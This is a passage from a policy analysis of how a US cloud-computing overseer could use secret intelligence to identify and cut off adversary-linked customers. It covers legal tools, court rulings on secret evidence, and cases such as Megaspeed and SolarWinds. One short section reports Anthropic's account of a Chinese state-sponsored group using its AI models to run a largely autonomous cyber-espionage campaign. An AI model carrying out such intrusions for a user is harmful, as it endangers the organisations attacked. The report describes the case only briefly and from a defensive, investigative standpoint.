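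A provider that closes an account may worry that the customer will sue. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter, which the 2021 cloud order relies on, shields anyone who complies in good faith with an instruction issued under it from liability. A formal order to close the account should protect the provider. An informal phone call probably would not, so the provider would have to rely on its contract.

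An intelligence agency can also divide its report with a tear line. The part above the line might quote the intercepted message, while the part below might state only that the trading company rents computing power for a foreign military research body. A provider could read the lower part without a clearance. The overseer could pass on the lower part within hours if the analyst writes both parts together, but could wait weeks if it has to request the lower part later.

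The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sharing of Cyber Threat Indicators and Defensive Measures by the Federal Government* (2016) encourages agencies to use tear lines for cyber threats, and cites a policy of producing unclassified reports that name the organisation an attacker is targeting. In the Singapore case, nobody is attacking the provider, and it needs the customer's name. An overseer would therefore have to persuade the intelligence agencies to write a different kind of report. It could give them a standing list of what it wants to know, as Homeland Security's cyber operations centre did, so that analysts would recognise when a tear line was worth writing.

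If the provider employs people with clearances, the overseer can brief them in more detail. In 2016 the Defense Department shared classified threat information with its contractors, and the FBI arranged temporary clearances for known or potential victims of attacks. Of the four candidates, CISA has the most regular contact of this kind with companies. A briefing reveals the least to the customer, but if an uncleared colleague manages the account, the cleared employee would have to ask that colleague to close it without explaining why. Many small resellers probably have no cleared staff.

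In an emergency, agency heads can release classified information to people without clearances, but only to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. A six-week calculation of airflow over a missile probably would not qualify.

An overseer that does not know which provider has the account can ask providers whether a named party is a customer. FinCEN already does this with banks, and OFAC can demand records from American companies when it investigates sanctions violations. The emergency powers act would let a president give a cloud overseer a similar power. It allows the President to require anyone to keep records of dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, and to hand over contracts, letters and reports under oath. A provider might object to a query about a Delaware shell company whose papers name only an American owner, because the overseer would first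 have to show some foreign interest.

The overseer does not have to give a reason for a query, and could hide the real name among fifty others. But the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each firm has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, and firms leak independently, there is a 2.5% chance of at least one leak when asking 25 core providers and about an 86% chance when asking 2,000 firms. It would make sense to ask the largest providers first, although a careful front company might choose a small reseller for that reason.

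| Method | What the customer could learn | Likely speed | Who can use it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public listing | Its own name and the published grounds | Months to prepare, then immediate | BIS and OFAC |
| Private letter | Little until the provider acts | Days or weeks | BIS, where export rules apply |
| Tear line | Little unless the provider leaks or acts | Hours if written in advance, otherwise weeks | All four, with the originating agency's permission |
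| Briefing for cleared staff | Very little until the provider acts | Days or weeks | CISA regularly, the others case by case |
| Query | That the government is interested in its name, if a recipient leaks | Two weeks in the version for banks | FinCEN for banks, OFAC for sanctions cases |

The speeds are rough estimates, except for the two weeks that banks have to search their accounts. An overseer could also combine the methods by using a query to find the account, briefing a cleared employee and then sending a formal order that gives no reasons.

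Chung suggests another approach, in which the government removes sensitive details from intelligence and shares general patterns with industry. It might describe how front companies choose their names or which cities they use as hubs. He points to the American decision to publish intelligence on Russia's military build-up, which he thinks helped Ukraine prepare and rallied its allies. Any of the four agencies could publish this kind of guidance without naming a customer. But the institute could read it too and choose a different kind of name for its next front company. General patterns would also match many innocent customers, so providers would need time and staff to check the matches.

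### When the originating agency refuses

The agency that collected the message can refuse to let the overseer pass it on. Under the 2016 procedures, that agency may also restrict what recipients do with a version it has already downgraded. A tear line might therefore come with an instruction not to show it to foreign-owned companies, which would exclude some resellers.

A refusal can be reasonable. If the NSA learns about ten fronts a year by reading the institute's messages, it may not want to lose that source to close one account. A foreign government may also have supplied the report on condition that nobody outside the intelligence agencies sees it. The overseer may disagree, but it often cannot judge the source's value because the originating agency does not have to explain what else the source provides.

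After a refusal, the overseer cannot publish the company's name, and a query or a tear line would also reveal it to outsiders. The overseer might still be able to look for the same facts elsewhere. An analyst who knows that the company works for the institute can search public records for evidence of the link that the overseer is free to cite. This is easier than finding the company from scratch, but the search may fail, and the agency may object if the search could reveal what prompted it.

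An overseer can hide its sources better if it also runs many routine checks. If it questions 300 customers a year because of unusual workloads or payments, the trading company will find it hard to tell whether a question about its Hong Kong payer came from an intercepted message. If the overseer contacts only a handful of customers, all of them guilty, each contact points to a secret source. Good routine checks therefore make originating agencies more likely to let the overseer act, and they also catch some customers on their own.

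None of the candidates can override an originating agency's refusal. Treasury's intelligence office, OIA, can write tear lines for its own analysis, but if an OIA report quotes an NSA intercept, the NSA still controls the quotation. Under the 2009 classification order, the Director of National Intelligence can order an intelligence agency to downgrade information after consulting that agency. An overseer could take an important case to the Director or the White House, but not every suspicious account. Asking the originating agency early would probably work better, before officials settle on a public listing that it will never approve.

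### What a judge can see in private

A judge normally decides a case on evidence that both sides have seen. But if officials based a determination under the emergency powers act on classified information, the government may submit that information to the reviewing court ex parte, meaning the other party does not receive it, and in camera, meaning the public does not see it. The overseer could therefore show the judge the intercepted message, and the trading company's lawyers would have to argue against it without having read it.

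The provision, section 1702(c), does not create a right to go to court, so the customer needs another legal basis for its lawsuit. It also covers only classified information. A confidential bank report on the Hong Kong payer is not classified, so the government would need another rule, or the judge's consent, to keep it from the company's lawyers. A 2019 law on North Korea sanctions has a broader provision, reproduced by FindLaw, that also covers law-enforcement information and anything else that a statute protects from disclosure.

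The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a similar rule for export controls, *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020). It took effect on 6 October 2020 without a public comment period. It covers nearly anything BIS does under the export regulations, including issuing a rule, refusing a licence or failing to act. Like the emergency powers act, it creates no right to judicial review. BIS based the rule on the president's classification order, so it has less legal weight than a provision that Congress wrote. The difference may be small in practice, since federal judges often accept secret filings in national-security cases.

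The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS stronger protection by limiting the claims a company can bring. Most challenges to federal decisions rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court overturn decisions that are arbitrary or lack enough evidence. The 2018 act exempts export-control work from that kind of review. A company on the Entity List can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers, but these claims are harder to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that BIS had no power to list it over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown that BIS clearly exceeded its powers.

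Companies have few ways to appeal within BIS either. Its rules let people appeal many decisions to the under secretary who runs the bureau, but not decisions on requests to leave the Entity List or the Unverified List.

### What the customer must still be told

The Constitution limits how much information the government can withhold from the people it acts against. The Fifth Amendment bars it from taking property without due process of law, and courts have had to decide what due process requires when some of the evidence is secret.

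The D.C. Circuit set a minimum standard in *Ralls v. CFIUS*. In March 2012, Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, near a naval site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, restricted Ralls's access to the wind farm sites. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies. Morgan Lewis notes that before this case, the government typically gave companies no information, classified or unclassified, about the basis for such decisions.

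In July 2014 the appeals court ruled that the order had deprived Ralls of its property without due process, according to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014). The government had to tell Ralls about the decision, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Ralls had no right to see the classified evidence, according to the National Law Review. Because the lower court had dismissed the due-process claim at an early stage, the appeals court could decide what process Ralls was due without weighing the secret evidence. The lower court then ordered CFIUS to give Ralls its unclassified information and factual findings. Ralls could reply in writing before CFIUS sent the President an updated recommendation, according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*.

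The right may be of little use when most of the file is secret. Nova Daly, who used to run CFIUS at the Treasury Department, told Inside Defense that little remains to share after officials remove classified material, anything derived from it and records of internal deliberation. In the Singapore case, the unclassified file might contain only the company's registration, its bills and a note about its heavy use of processors. The company could explain all of these without ever learning about the message that decided the case.

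The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit asked for more in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, Inc. v. US Department of Treasury* (2012). Al Haramain was a small Islamic charity in Oregon that shared leaders with a much larger Saudi organisation. OFAC froze its assets in February 2004 and listed it as a terrorist entity that September. The charity asked OFAC to reconsider in early 2005, heard nothing and sued in August 2007. According to the court's opinion, OFAC did not give specific reasons for keeping it on the list until February 2008, almost four years after the freeze. It gave three, in a memorandum with much of the text blacked out.

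Georgetown Law's *al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Dep't of Treasury* records that the court accepted OFAC's use of classified information but found that the agency had given the charity inadequate notice. Willamette Law Online's *Al Haramain Islamic v. U.S. Dept of Treasury* (2011) adds that the government must try to reduce the harm secret evidence does to the other side. It can, for example, write an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a clearance read the file. The charity still lost its challenge to the listing, because the court thought better notice would not have changed the outcome and found enough evidence for two of OFAC's three reasons.

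A summary for the trading company might resemble the text below a tear line, stating that the government believes the company rents processors for a foreign military institute. The originating agency might object to disclosing even that. A cleared lawyer could read the full message but could not ask her client about it, so she might not notice that the "Li Wei" it names is a different person with the same name.

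The court also held that OFAC had violated the charity's right against unreasonable seizures by freezing its assets without a warrant, but it limited this ruling to American organisations located in the United States. Only stopping a customer from opening new accounts doesn't seize anything, but locking a Delaware company out of data it has stored with a provider could raise the same problem.

The government's obligations to the Singapore company are less clear. American courts have generally denied due-process rights to foreign organisations that have no property or presence in the United States. A paid-up cloud contract or data on an American server might count as property, but the cases on wind farms and frozen bank accounts do not settle that. The Delaware shell company with the American nominee has a stronger claim to see the evidence, although it may be working for the same institute.

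The D.C. Circuit relied only on the public record when it upheld the TikTok law in December 2024, although the Justice Department had submitted classified material that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The law barred American app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court also relied only on the public record when it upheld the law in January 2025, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that he was pleased it had not considered the secret evidence.

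That result is encouraging for an overseer with a good public case, but it doesn't show that secret evidence alone would have been enough. TikTok was also challenging a law that Congress had passed after long public debate. A finding by one official against an obscure trading company might rest on very little public evidence, and the judge would then have to decide how far to trust the message.

### When the record is too thin

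In January 2021 the Defense Department listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from owning its shares. Two months later, in *Xiaomi Corporation, et al. v. Department of Defense, et al* (2021), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the restrictions. The department had explained its decision in a two-page memo that misquoted the law it was applying and relied on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report: the company was investing in AI and fifth-generation mobile networks, and its chief executive had won a state award for entrepreneurs. More than 500 people, including the maker of a well-known chilli sauce, had received the award since 2004.

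The judge gave the department extra deference because the case involved national security, but still found the evidence inadequate. Government lawyers had told him they did not plan to rely on any other evidence. It is unclear whether the department had classified reports on Xiaomi, but a report it leaves out of the record cannot help it in court. The government dropped the listing in May 2021. That month the same judge suspended another listing in *Luokung Technology Corp. et al v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2021).

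Mistakes like this can be expensive for the company. Xiaomi lost about $10 billion in market value within five weeks of the listing, and sovereign immunity kept it from recovering the money from the government. This was one reason the judge acted before a full trial. A small front company would lose far less, but a large commercial customer that lost its processors during a training run might persuade a judge to act just as quickly.

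The judge also rejected the department's broad definition of a company "affiliated" with the Chinese military, which included companies with a common purpose or a close association. He decided that affiliation required effective control by the military, or common ownership or control. He worried that the department's reasoning could apply to any Chinese company whose technology had a military use. A cloud overseer would face the same objection if it restricted customers just because they were Chinese and trained AI models. The intercepted message would be much better evidence, because in it the institute tells the trading company's director what to do.

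### Does the choice of agency matter in court?

If the protection for secret evidence comes from the emergency powers act, any agency that uses the act should have that protection. The wording of Section 1702(c) supports this argument because it applies to determinations made under the section and does not name an agency. If a president moved the cloud order's work to Treasury or CISA under the same act, the protection would therefore still apply. On that basis, none of the candidate agencies has an advantage in showing classified evidence to a judge.

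The North Korea law is a possible counterexample, because it specifically authorizes the Secretary of the Treasury to submit secret evidence. But it covers only findings and penalties under that part of the law, so it would help Treasury with very few cloud customers. It also shows that Congress can tie the protection for secret evidence to one official. If Congress created a cloud overseer by statute instead of leaving the job to a presidential order, the overseer's ability to submit secret evidence would depend on that statute.

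The argument is also weaker when the overseer fines a provider. Section 1702(c) covers determinations "made under this section", but the penalties come from section 1705, so a provider accused of ignoring a restriction could argue that the government must show it all the evidence behind the fine. Any agency would face this problem equally, and the overseer could often avoid it by relying on the provider's own records. In a criminal case, prosecutors cannot ask a jury to convict on evidence the defendant has never seen.

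BIS has an advantage in cases under the export rules because its actions there are exempt from APA review. If the trading company rented enough advanced chips in a Malaysian data centre, BIS could restrict the supply with little risk of a ruling like the one on Xiaomi. If the company instead rented a server in Virginia, BIS would have to rely on the cloud order and would probably face the same review as Treasury.

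The agencies would not have to argue these cases themselves. The Justice Department defended the government in both *Ralls* and *Al Haramain*, and the same lawyer, Douglas Letter, worked on both. But the department can defend only the record that the agency assembled. In *Al Haramain*, OFAC exchanged large volumes of documents with the charity, gave three reasons for its final decision and kept the listing even though one of them failed. The Defense Department lost a case in which it supported its decision with two pages. One case from each agency is too few to rank them, but OFAC has built many more of these records than the other candidates, and CISA and NIST have hardly any experience defending a decision to cut off a foreign customer.

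## Were known evasive customers found through secret or open information?

The Singapore trading company is a made-up example, and few real cases include evidence as clear as its intercepted message. In public accounts, a security company, a provider, a journalist or an export inspector has usually found the first sign of an adversary-linked customer. Secret reports played the largest part in the case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company. Officials who had seen them reportedly spent about a year urging the Commerce Department to act.

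### Attacks from rented American servers

In 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, whose software manages computer networks. In early 2021, Chinese hackers broke into organisations through flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. A witness told the House Appropriations Committee (2021) that both groups had deliberately used American infrastructure to attack tens of thousands of organisations in a short time.

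Private companies exposed both the SolarWinds and Exchange campaigns before the government did, according to CyberScoop's *US lacks visibility into digital espionage at home, NSA boss says*. The security firm FireEye found the SolarWinds code in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own systems, about nine months after the first infected updates were released. Another firm, Volexity, noticed the Exchange attacks in January 2021, and Microsoft released fixes in early March.

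Both firms started with the victims' computers, so they learned what the hackers had done before they knew who had rented the servers. In April 2021 the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds campaign. That judgement probably drew on secret reporting, which may have helped identify the customer even though it had not revealed the attack.

General Paul Nakasone, then the director of the NSA, told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 25 March 2021 that foreign hackers were using American networks to avoid detection by the agency. He said they knew that the NSA collects intelligence only abroad, a limit set by law, as Michigan Public (2021) reports. "We can't see all the dots," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Nakasone warns adversaries hack unseen in US* (2021). A hacker could sign up with an American internet provider, carry out an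 attack and leave before investigators obtained a warrant. Nakasone raised the problem repeatedly but did not ask for new powers, The Record's *NSA director says U.S. has a blind spot for detecting attacks* (2021) reports.

At the time, the NSA could use section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. But it had to know whom to target, and there may be no sign that a foreigner is using a rented server in Virginia. The FBI can investigate inside the United States, but it also needs a reason to look at a particular account.

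Even an overseer that could read every NSA report would therefore have no list of suspicious servers in the United States. The NSA might know the names of hackers in Moscow, and a provider might know that a new Delaware company had rented a server, but someone would have to connect the two. The legal limit matters less in Malaysia or Singapore, where the NSA may collect. Intelligence is therefore likely to reveal more about customers of foreign data centres, the subject of the November 2026 rule, than about the hackers on American servers who prompted the 2021 cloud order.

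### A campaign in a provider's own records

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented cyber-espionage campaign that AI had carried out largely by itself. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group that it named GTG-1002, according to AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025). By Anthropic's account, it noticed the activity among its own customers in mid-September and investigated for about ten days, closing accounts as it found them.

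Anthropic sells access to a model, so it can examine the instructions that customers give it. Many cloud providers lack this advantage, because a company that rents out bare processors sees little beyond how heavily a customer uses them. The public account, including the claim that a state sponsored the group, comes from Anthropic itself. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said he was not familiar with the details.

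### Chinese institutions that published their plans

Reporters identified some customers from public documents. In *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals*, Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld (2024) reported for Reuters that state-linked Chinese institutions were using American clouds to reach chips and AI models they could not otherwise get. The reporters reviewed more than 50 tender documents that institutions had posted on public Chinese databases over the previous year. The Taipei Times (2024), which carried the story, reported that at least 11 institutions had sought access to restricted American technology or cloud services.

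Data Center Dynamics' *State-linked Chinese entities use AWS for access to high-end chips* names Shenzhen University and Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College as users of advanced chips through Amazon Web Services (AWS). Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, had used or shown interest in AI models through AWS. Digital Watch's *Amazon and rivals supply Chinese firms with US tech* reports that in several cases the institutions went through Chinese intermediaries, so AWS's account records might have listed only the intermediary, even though the public tender identified the real user. An analyst who could read Chinese and knew where to search did not need a clearance to find these users.

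The discovery had little immediate effect because the rentals were legal. AWS replied that it complied with all applicable US laws. The BIS rule on remote access to chips took effect more than two years later, and a university that rented a few servers would probably fall below the rule's threshold.

The tenders are also a poor way to find customers who are trying to hide. A public university may have to advertise its purchases, but a weapons laboratory can buy through a front company without publishing a tender.

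### How officials noticed Megaspeed

Megaspeed runs data centres, so it is more like a cloud provider than a cloud customer. US authorities suspected it of diverting some of its Nvidia chips to China, which could break export rules. It also reportedly served Alibaba and other Chinese customers remotely, which was not in itself illegal, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no charges are public.

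The company's size made it easy to notice. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that it began in 2023 as the Singapore offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. It was little known in the industry but committed to buying about $2 billion worth of Nvidia processors over a year.

The volume of Megaspeed's purchases led a BIS official to visit its Malaysian data centre in September 2024, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of reporting by The New York Times. Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, and officials worried that Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no firm proof.

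In November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce had opened the inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity through "proactive monitoring", according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. That could include a secret tip, but an unknown company that ordered $2 billion worth of chips could have attracted attention without one.

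In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that in June, agents inspected a Megaspeed site with the Singapore authorities and interviewed Alice Huang, then the company's chief executive, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the same month. Commerce's request for records, an ordinary legal power, may have prompted Nvidia's decision, although the departments did not say so.

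Other suppliers may have kept selling to Megaspeed. In November 2025 Malaysian trade records showed that Megaspeed had imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. Nvidia had told the government that inspections found its hardware in the right places. Bloomberg compared Nvidia's figures with trade records and concluded that they left out 50,000 chips that hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. Nvidia later said it had inspected more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but would not say how many chips it found.

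Bloomberg also traced Dell servers to Shanghai through a loan filing. A company called Aperia had bought them in Singapore. RedState's *Nvidia Scandal Gets Worse* (2026), a partisan account of the reporting, adds that the filing did not show how the servers reached China or whether Alice Huang was involved. Such records can locate equipment or show that an inventory is wrong, but they may not show who gave the orders.

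### What secret reporting added

US intelligence indicated that Alice Huang was in contact with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security from spring 2025 until autumn 2026, according to The New York Times' *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026). The reported contacts began months after the BIS visit to Malaysia, so they do not explain why Commerce opened its inquiry. The agencies may, however, have had earlier reports that remain secret.

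Barnes, Mickle and colleagues report in *China's top spy agency recruited woman who targeted Nvidia's Jensen Huang* that a classified memo circulated in spring 2026 described Alice Huang as a spy whom the agency had recruited to gather information on Nvidia's chief executive. The two are not related, but they had a personal relationship. China and Nvidia deny the claims. US officials disagreed about the evidence, and the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence both said in November that they had reached no conclusion, according to Business Today's *Alice Huang reportedly contacted Chinese intelligence for over a year*. Two sources told Reuters that she was probably someone who shared information rather than a fully trained spy.

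A company register would not have revealed contacts like these. But even if the memo was right, it did not establish where the chips went. An export official would still need shipping records, serial numbers or another inspection to show that Megaspeed had diverted them.

Some people who could have used the intelligence apparently did not receive it. Singapore police had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025, and Singapore asked the United States for help in September. Singapore says it got "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). RedState reports that federal officials never told Jensen Huang they suspected Alice Huang of links to Chinese spies, perhaps to protect their surveillance of her.

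### Why Commerce took so long to list Megaspeed

The investigation into Megaspeed was public by October 2025, when The New York Times reported on it. That month Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to examine the company's ownership and its possible use of shell companies, according to Newsmax's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025).

*Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Lutnick and his advisers to act since that autumn. Its sources said Lutnick resisted because he feared worsening the trade war with China. He received the intelligence memo in May 2026, but Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for another six months.

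Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that his department, the Defense and State departments and the US Trade Representative had favoured blacklisting Megaspeed "for months". "But Commerce has the pen," he added (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). Asked by an interviewer whether Congress needed to step in, he said the government already had all the authorities it needed (The Straits Times, *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*).

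In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel contacted the BIS investigators and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given him permission. Business Today reports that staff then had to send requests involving Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval. Later that year, the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work while prosecutors pursued a criminal case, which may explain part of the delay. NDTV Profit found no evidence that Kessler told investigators to change their findings, and it is not established that Nvidia's approach caused the transfer. Commerce says it handled the case "strictly by the book".

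Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, while the criminal investigation was still open. Prosecutors sometimes want regulators to wait so that a suspect does not learn too much, but the investigation did not rule out a listing. The listing came 15 days after The New York Times revealed the intelligence memo and more than two years after the BIS visit to Malaysia. Officials may have had new evidence they have not released, but the timing suggests that public pressure made a large difference.

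The listing covered seven companies, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity, in a deal secured by some of their assets. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that the listing is a mistake. The deal resembles the rentals a cloud overseer would examine. Companies often have to register pledges of their assets, so a careful registry search might have found the connection.

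It is also unclear how much the listing changes. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argues that it will barely affect Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia chips, because Commerce left out a designation that extends the restrictions to more foreign-made products. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and Commerce will now refuse Megaspeed a licence by default.

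### Other customers the government already knew about

Commerce added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing. It held off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. Some of those companies may not deserve a listing, but officials had already identified them.

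The Tencent case concerns a rental more directly. Rogelberg cites a New York Times report that officials asked the American cloud company Oracle about cancelling a $7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. Kessler told them Lutnick objected because cancelling would stop the shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Identifying Tencent as the customer required no secret report, but its nationality and size alone do not prove that the Chinese government would use the chips.

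BIS can also be slow to act after it has already listed a company. It restricted Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, in 2023, but did not list six of its subsidiaries until March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. Some of them had helped Inspur get around the restrictions. BIS could probably have found the subsidiaries in company registers.

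### When officials credited intelligence

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo claiming that Alibaba gave customer data, including internet addresses and payment records, to the Chinese authorities and military. The memo used intelligence, including newly declassified "top secret" information, according to XTB's *Alibaba sell-off extends amid White House national security concerns* (2025). The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called them completely false.

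That memo concerned how Alibaba treated its own cloud customers, so it is not a case of intelligence exposing someone who rented American processors. Its conclusion was published without the evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether the White House had an intercepted message, an informant or a weaker source.

Even less is public about how officials found the suspects in prosecutions. The Justice and Commerce departments say prosecutors charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Their joint statement praised the officials involved but did not explain how each case started. Some may have begun with an informant or an intelligence report, and others with a customs form.

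The table groups the main cases by the source that led to the discovery or added the most important new fact. Megaspeed appears three times because different sources revealed different parts of the case.

| Source of discovery | Case | How long it took | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security firms' investigations | SolarWinds | About nine months after the first infected updates | The government blamed Russia four months later |
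| Security firms' investigations | Microsoft Exchange | Weeks | Microsoft released fixes in March 2021 |
| Provider records | Anthropic's GTG-1002 case | About ten days to investigate after the first warning | Anthropic closed the accounts |
| Journalists reading tenders | 11 Chinese institutions | Up to a year after the tenders appeared | No known penalties, because the rentals were legal |
| Export monitoring and inspection | Megaspeed's purchases | About a year after the company began | Entity List, more than two years after the visit |
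| Trade records and company filings | Megaspeed's imports and Aperia's servers | Unclear | More questions from journalists and Congress |
| Informants | None confirmed, though one may have supplied the Funnull documents | Unclear | OFAC sanctioned Funnull |
| Intelligence | Alice Huang's suspected ties | About a year from the first reported contact to the memo | Entity List, after the memo became public |

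### Why public cases undercount intelligence

The table can't show which source finds the most evasive customers, because intelligence agencies keep most of their successes secret. Suppose the agencies find 40 customers and publish one case in ten, while journalists find 10 and publish every case. The public would see 4 cases from intelligence and 10 from journalism, even though the agencies found four times as many. Even a moderate difference in publication rates could reverse the order.

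Some cases that appear to rest on open information may have started with secret intelligence. An official who has read an intercepted message can tell a journalist where to look, or find the same facts in public records. The New York Times relied on people familiar with classified reports for its account of Alice Huang's contacts. The phrase "proactive monitoring" could refer to many different sources, and both departments had reason to present their work favourably while Congress was criticising them.

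Secrecy also hides intelligence failures. Agencies rarely disclose that they read a front company's messages and misunderstood them, and journalists don't usually publish investigations that found nothing. The most skilful customers may have escaped everyone, and any who did are missing from counts of known cases.

Still, public cases can show that open information was sometimes enough. The tender documents identified Chinese users that intermediaries might have hidden from AWS. Bloomberg found a gap in Nvidia's account of its chips by comparing records. An agency with classified access may have already known about both, but if so, it took no visible action at the time.

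### Not knowing and not acting

In the SolarWinds and Exchange intrusions, the main failure seems to have been that officials did not see the attacks in time, partly because of limits on domestic surveillance. Better records at cloud providers might have helped investigators trace who had rented the servers, even if identity checks had not kept the hackers out.

The Chinese institutions' rentals are harder to classify. Officials may not have read the tenders, but even if they had, BIS could not have punished the rentals, which were legal. The government would first have had to change the law or write a new rule.

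The main obstacle in the Megaspeed case seems to have shifted from finding evidence to acting on it. In 2024, BIS suspected that chips were going to China but lacked proof, so better intelligence about their movements could have helped a great deal. By autumn 2025, White House and intelligence officials were asking for action. Business Today reports that BIS had enough evidence to proceed, although this claim comes from an account of an unfinished investigation. From then on, the weak point in the five-factor model was the share of cases on which the agency could act, and more access to classified intelligence would have done little to raise it.

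Treasury would not necessarily have acted sooner as overseer. Bessent favoured a listing, but a department can more easily support a restriction when another department has to impose it and answer for the damage to trade. He and Lutnick were also rivals who had both wanted to run Treasury. Treasury had its own sanctions power throughout the dispute and apparently did not use it against Megaspeed. OFAC may have lacked evidence that the company met the criteria of any sanctions programme, or officials may have thought a full freeze too severe.

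## Must the overseer belong to the intelligence community, or can it borrow what it needs?

The overseer does not have to belong to the intelligence community (IC), because it can borrow what it needs to find out whether any US agency has heard of the Singapore trading company: an analyst with a clearance, a classified computer and colleagues at the intelligence agencies who will answer questions. It would have more trouble getting a consistent say in what the agencies collect, and the agencies can take back the people they lend.

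Almost all the published proposals concern the Commerce Department, and range from a full intelligence agency to about ten officers on loan. Their supporters were mostly thinking of export controls and foreign investment, so some of the arguments apply only loosely to a regulator of cloud providers.

### A nineteenth intelligence agency

Jonathan Panikoff oversaw the IC's part in reviews of foreign investment before he joined the Atlantic Council, a think tank, in 2022. He wants Commerce to have its own intelligence agency, which would be the IC's nineteenth member. According to Modern Diplomacy's *US already have 18 Intelligence Agencies. Still need one more*, he found that the hardest investment cases usually involved advanced technology or technology with both civilian and military uses, an area where Commerce plays a critical role. Most IC members are part of a department or a military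 service and work for its head, but the Secretary of Commerce has no such office.

His best point is that an analyst at a Commerce agency might start by asking where the military institute gets its processors, while an analyst at another agency could study the institute for years without wondering about it. The Commerce analyst could also search other agencies' reports herself instead of waiting for someone to send them, and she could ask collectors to look for the institute's suppliers. In the five-factor model, membership could therefore raise both the share of hidden customers that the IC knows about and the share of that knowledge that reaches the overseer.

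The President could designate a Commerce office as an intelligence element without a new law, but Congress would have to pay for the staff. Treasury's intelligence office, OIA, took three years to grow from 45 people to 135. A Commerce agency would probably need about as long, and it would compete with the rest of the intelligence community for analysts who understand both China and computing.

Panikoff's examples are spyware and other threats hidden in foreign technology. An agency built to serve the whole department would also have to cover investments, supply chains and perhaps trade talks, so a front company renting processors might be a low priority, as it might be at Treasury. Membership in the intelligence community also guarantees less influence than he seems to assume. OIA is a full member, yet its staff say the Director of National Intelligence rarely consulted it about AI.

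The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) goes further. The commission, which advises Congress, recommends merging BIS, the sanctions office OFAC and the export-control offices of the State and Defense departments into one body within the IC. That body would have real-time intelligence on evasion networks and enforcement powers comparable to Treasury's, and it would answer to one cabinet official or directly to the President. An analyst who found the intercepted message could then take it to a colleague who could restrict the trading company. The FBI already combines intelligence work with police powers.

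The commission's list of offices to merge does not name OIA or the financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, but it allows for other organisations. If they stayed at Treasury, the merger would separate OFAC from the analysts Congress told to support it. The commission expects the merger to take several years and asks for help for BIS in the meantime.

### Ten officers on loan

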